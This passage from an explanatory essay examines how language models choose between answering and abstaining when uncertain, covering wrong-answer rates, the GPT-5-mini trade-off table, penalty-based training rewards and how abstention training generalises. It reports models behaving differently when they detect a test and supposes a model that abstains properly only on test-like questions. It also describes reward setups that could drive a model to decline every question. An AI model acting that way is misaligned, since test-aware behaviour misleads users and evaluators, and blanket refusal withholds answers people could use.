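Some measured behaviour is still hard to defend under any reasonable reading. When GPT-5.5 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in about 22 of 32 cases, or 69%. These scores can be unfair to a model that words its guesses carefully, because a reply that begins "I would guess" may do what the documents ask and still count as wrong. But the four models given explicit penalties of 3 and 9 answered too often despite clear instructions about when to abstain.

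A user also can't learn from the documents where a particular model is reliable. The documents describe how a model should behave when it is uncertain, but they don't report where anyone has measured its error.

### What abstaining costs

A model that declines too often is also unreliable, in the sense that users can't count on getting an answer that it could have given. GPT-5-mini gives a rough measure of this cost. In the SimpleQA experiment, it declined 63.2% of the questions by default. When the prompt told it always to guess, its results changed as follows:

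| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Always make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

For every 100 questions, caution meant about 6 fewer right answers and about 56 fewer wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses made without it were right. Caution is therefore useful to someone who will act on the answer without checking it. It is less useful to someone who can check in seconds, such as a historian with an archive open, because even an unlikely guess can give her a useful lead.

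The loss of right answers from the safeguard of asking twice varied by model. For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell by 10 percentage points and wrong ones by 19, so right answers made up about a third of the net loss in answers. For GPT-5, they made up about a fifth.

A hedged answer can be almost as unhelpful as a refusal. The study of opening phrases found that hardly anyone relies on an answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure". If a chatbot adds such a phrase to every reply, users either disregard its good answers or learn to ignore the phrase. OpenAI's system card treats excessive hedging as a fault in itself and reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats.

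Those refusals mostly concern safety rather than missing knowledge. A chatbot that won't explain how bleach works has an answer and withholds it. The user goes without the information in either case, but a developer couldn't tell how cautious or how honest the model is from a record that counted both kinds of refusal together.

Unanswerable questions may also be rare in ordinary use, in which case many flags would be false alarms. If 5% of questions are unanswerable and a probe correctly classifies 80% of each kind, 83% of the questions refused by software that rejects every flagged question would be answerable.

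Liu and colleagues mostly avoided losing accuracy on solvable problems, at least on their own test problems. Across the five models, that accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points. Dynasor-CoT, an existing method that cuts reasoning short, reduced accuracy more. It raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct abstention rate from 21% to 56% but lowered its accuracy on solvable problems from 69.7% to 62.7%. With the probe-based method, the same model's correct abstention rate was 74% and its accuracy on solvable problems was 67.3%.

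### Training a model to abstain

The scoring rule with a penalty can also serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the model's guesses on a question are right one time in ten. If right answers earn 1 and all other replies earn 0, guesses average 0.1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so training teaches the model to stop abstaining. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, guesses average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and "I don't know" still earns 0, so training favours abstaining.

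The size of the penalty also matters during training. A model that is right 60% of the time averages −0.6 per guess under a penalty of 3. If it can't yet tell its right guesses from its wrong ones, the quickest way to increase its reward is to decline every question, and it may then stop producing the answers it needs to learn the difference. Varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt, as open rubrics do, would give the model an incentive to keep both answering and declining.

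Training with the reward also requires questions that have no answer, labeled as unanswerable. Otherwise a model learns to decline hard questions but not ones with false premises or missing details. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example replies, also needs these questions.

Such training may not carry over reliably from one kind of question to another. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on which of two replies people prefer, improved abstention on most of the kinds of question in *AbstentionBench*, but worsened it on questions whose context lacked a key detail, with a sharp drop during the supervised stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included few prompts of that kind. If so, training on other kinds of unanswerable question didn't teach the model to recognise this one reliably.

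Research on stated confidence is similarly divided. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work by Kapoor and colleagues in which fine-tuning improved models' verbal statements of uncertainty. They also cite several papers that found such statements had limited accuracy and generalised poorly.

OpenAI says Astra improved on a range of tests, including tests for deceptive replies. It considers this some evidence that the training generalises, because the tests include situations outside the training data. It also says that failures remain and that the model's reasoning sometimes shows awareness of being tested. A model that abstains properly only when a question looks like a test would do well on all the benchmarks in this section but still mislead its users.

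Developers can test for carry-over the way the estate agent tested her detector on top-floor flats. Liu and colleagues used problems that had been made unanswerable in five ways, such as by deleting key information, making it ambiguous or removing the question. A developer could train a model on four of these and test it on the fifth, then do the same with whole subjects, training on mathematics and testing on medicine. Each test should also include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that had learned only to decline more often would get full marks.

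Instructions can help models abstain without any further training. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing the situations in which a model should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, and the share of their abstentions that were justified didn't fall significantly. But the prompt can cover only the kinds of failure its writer has already thought of, and the researchers doubt that it gives a model a better grasp of uncertainty.
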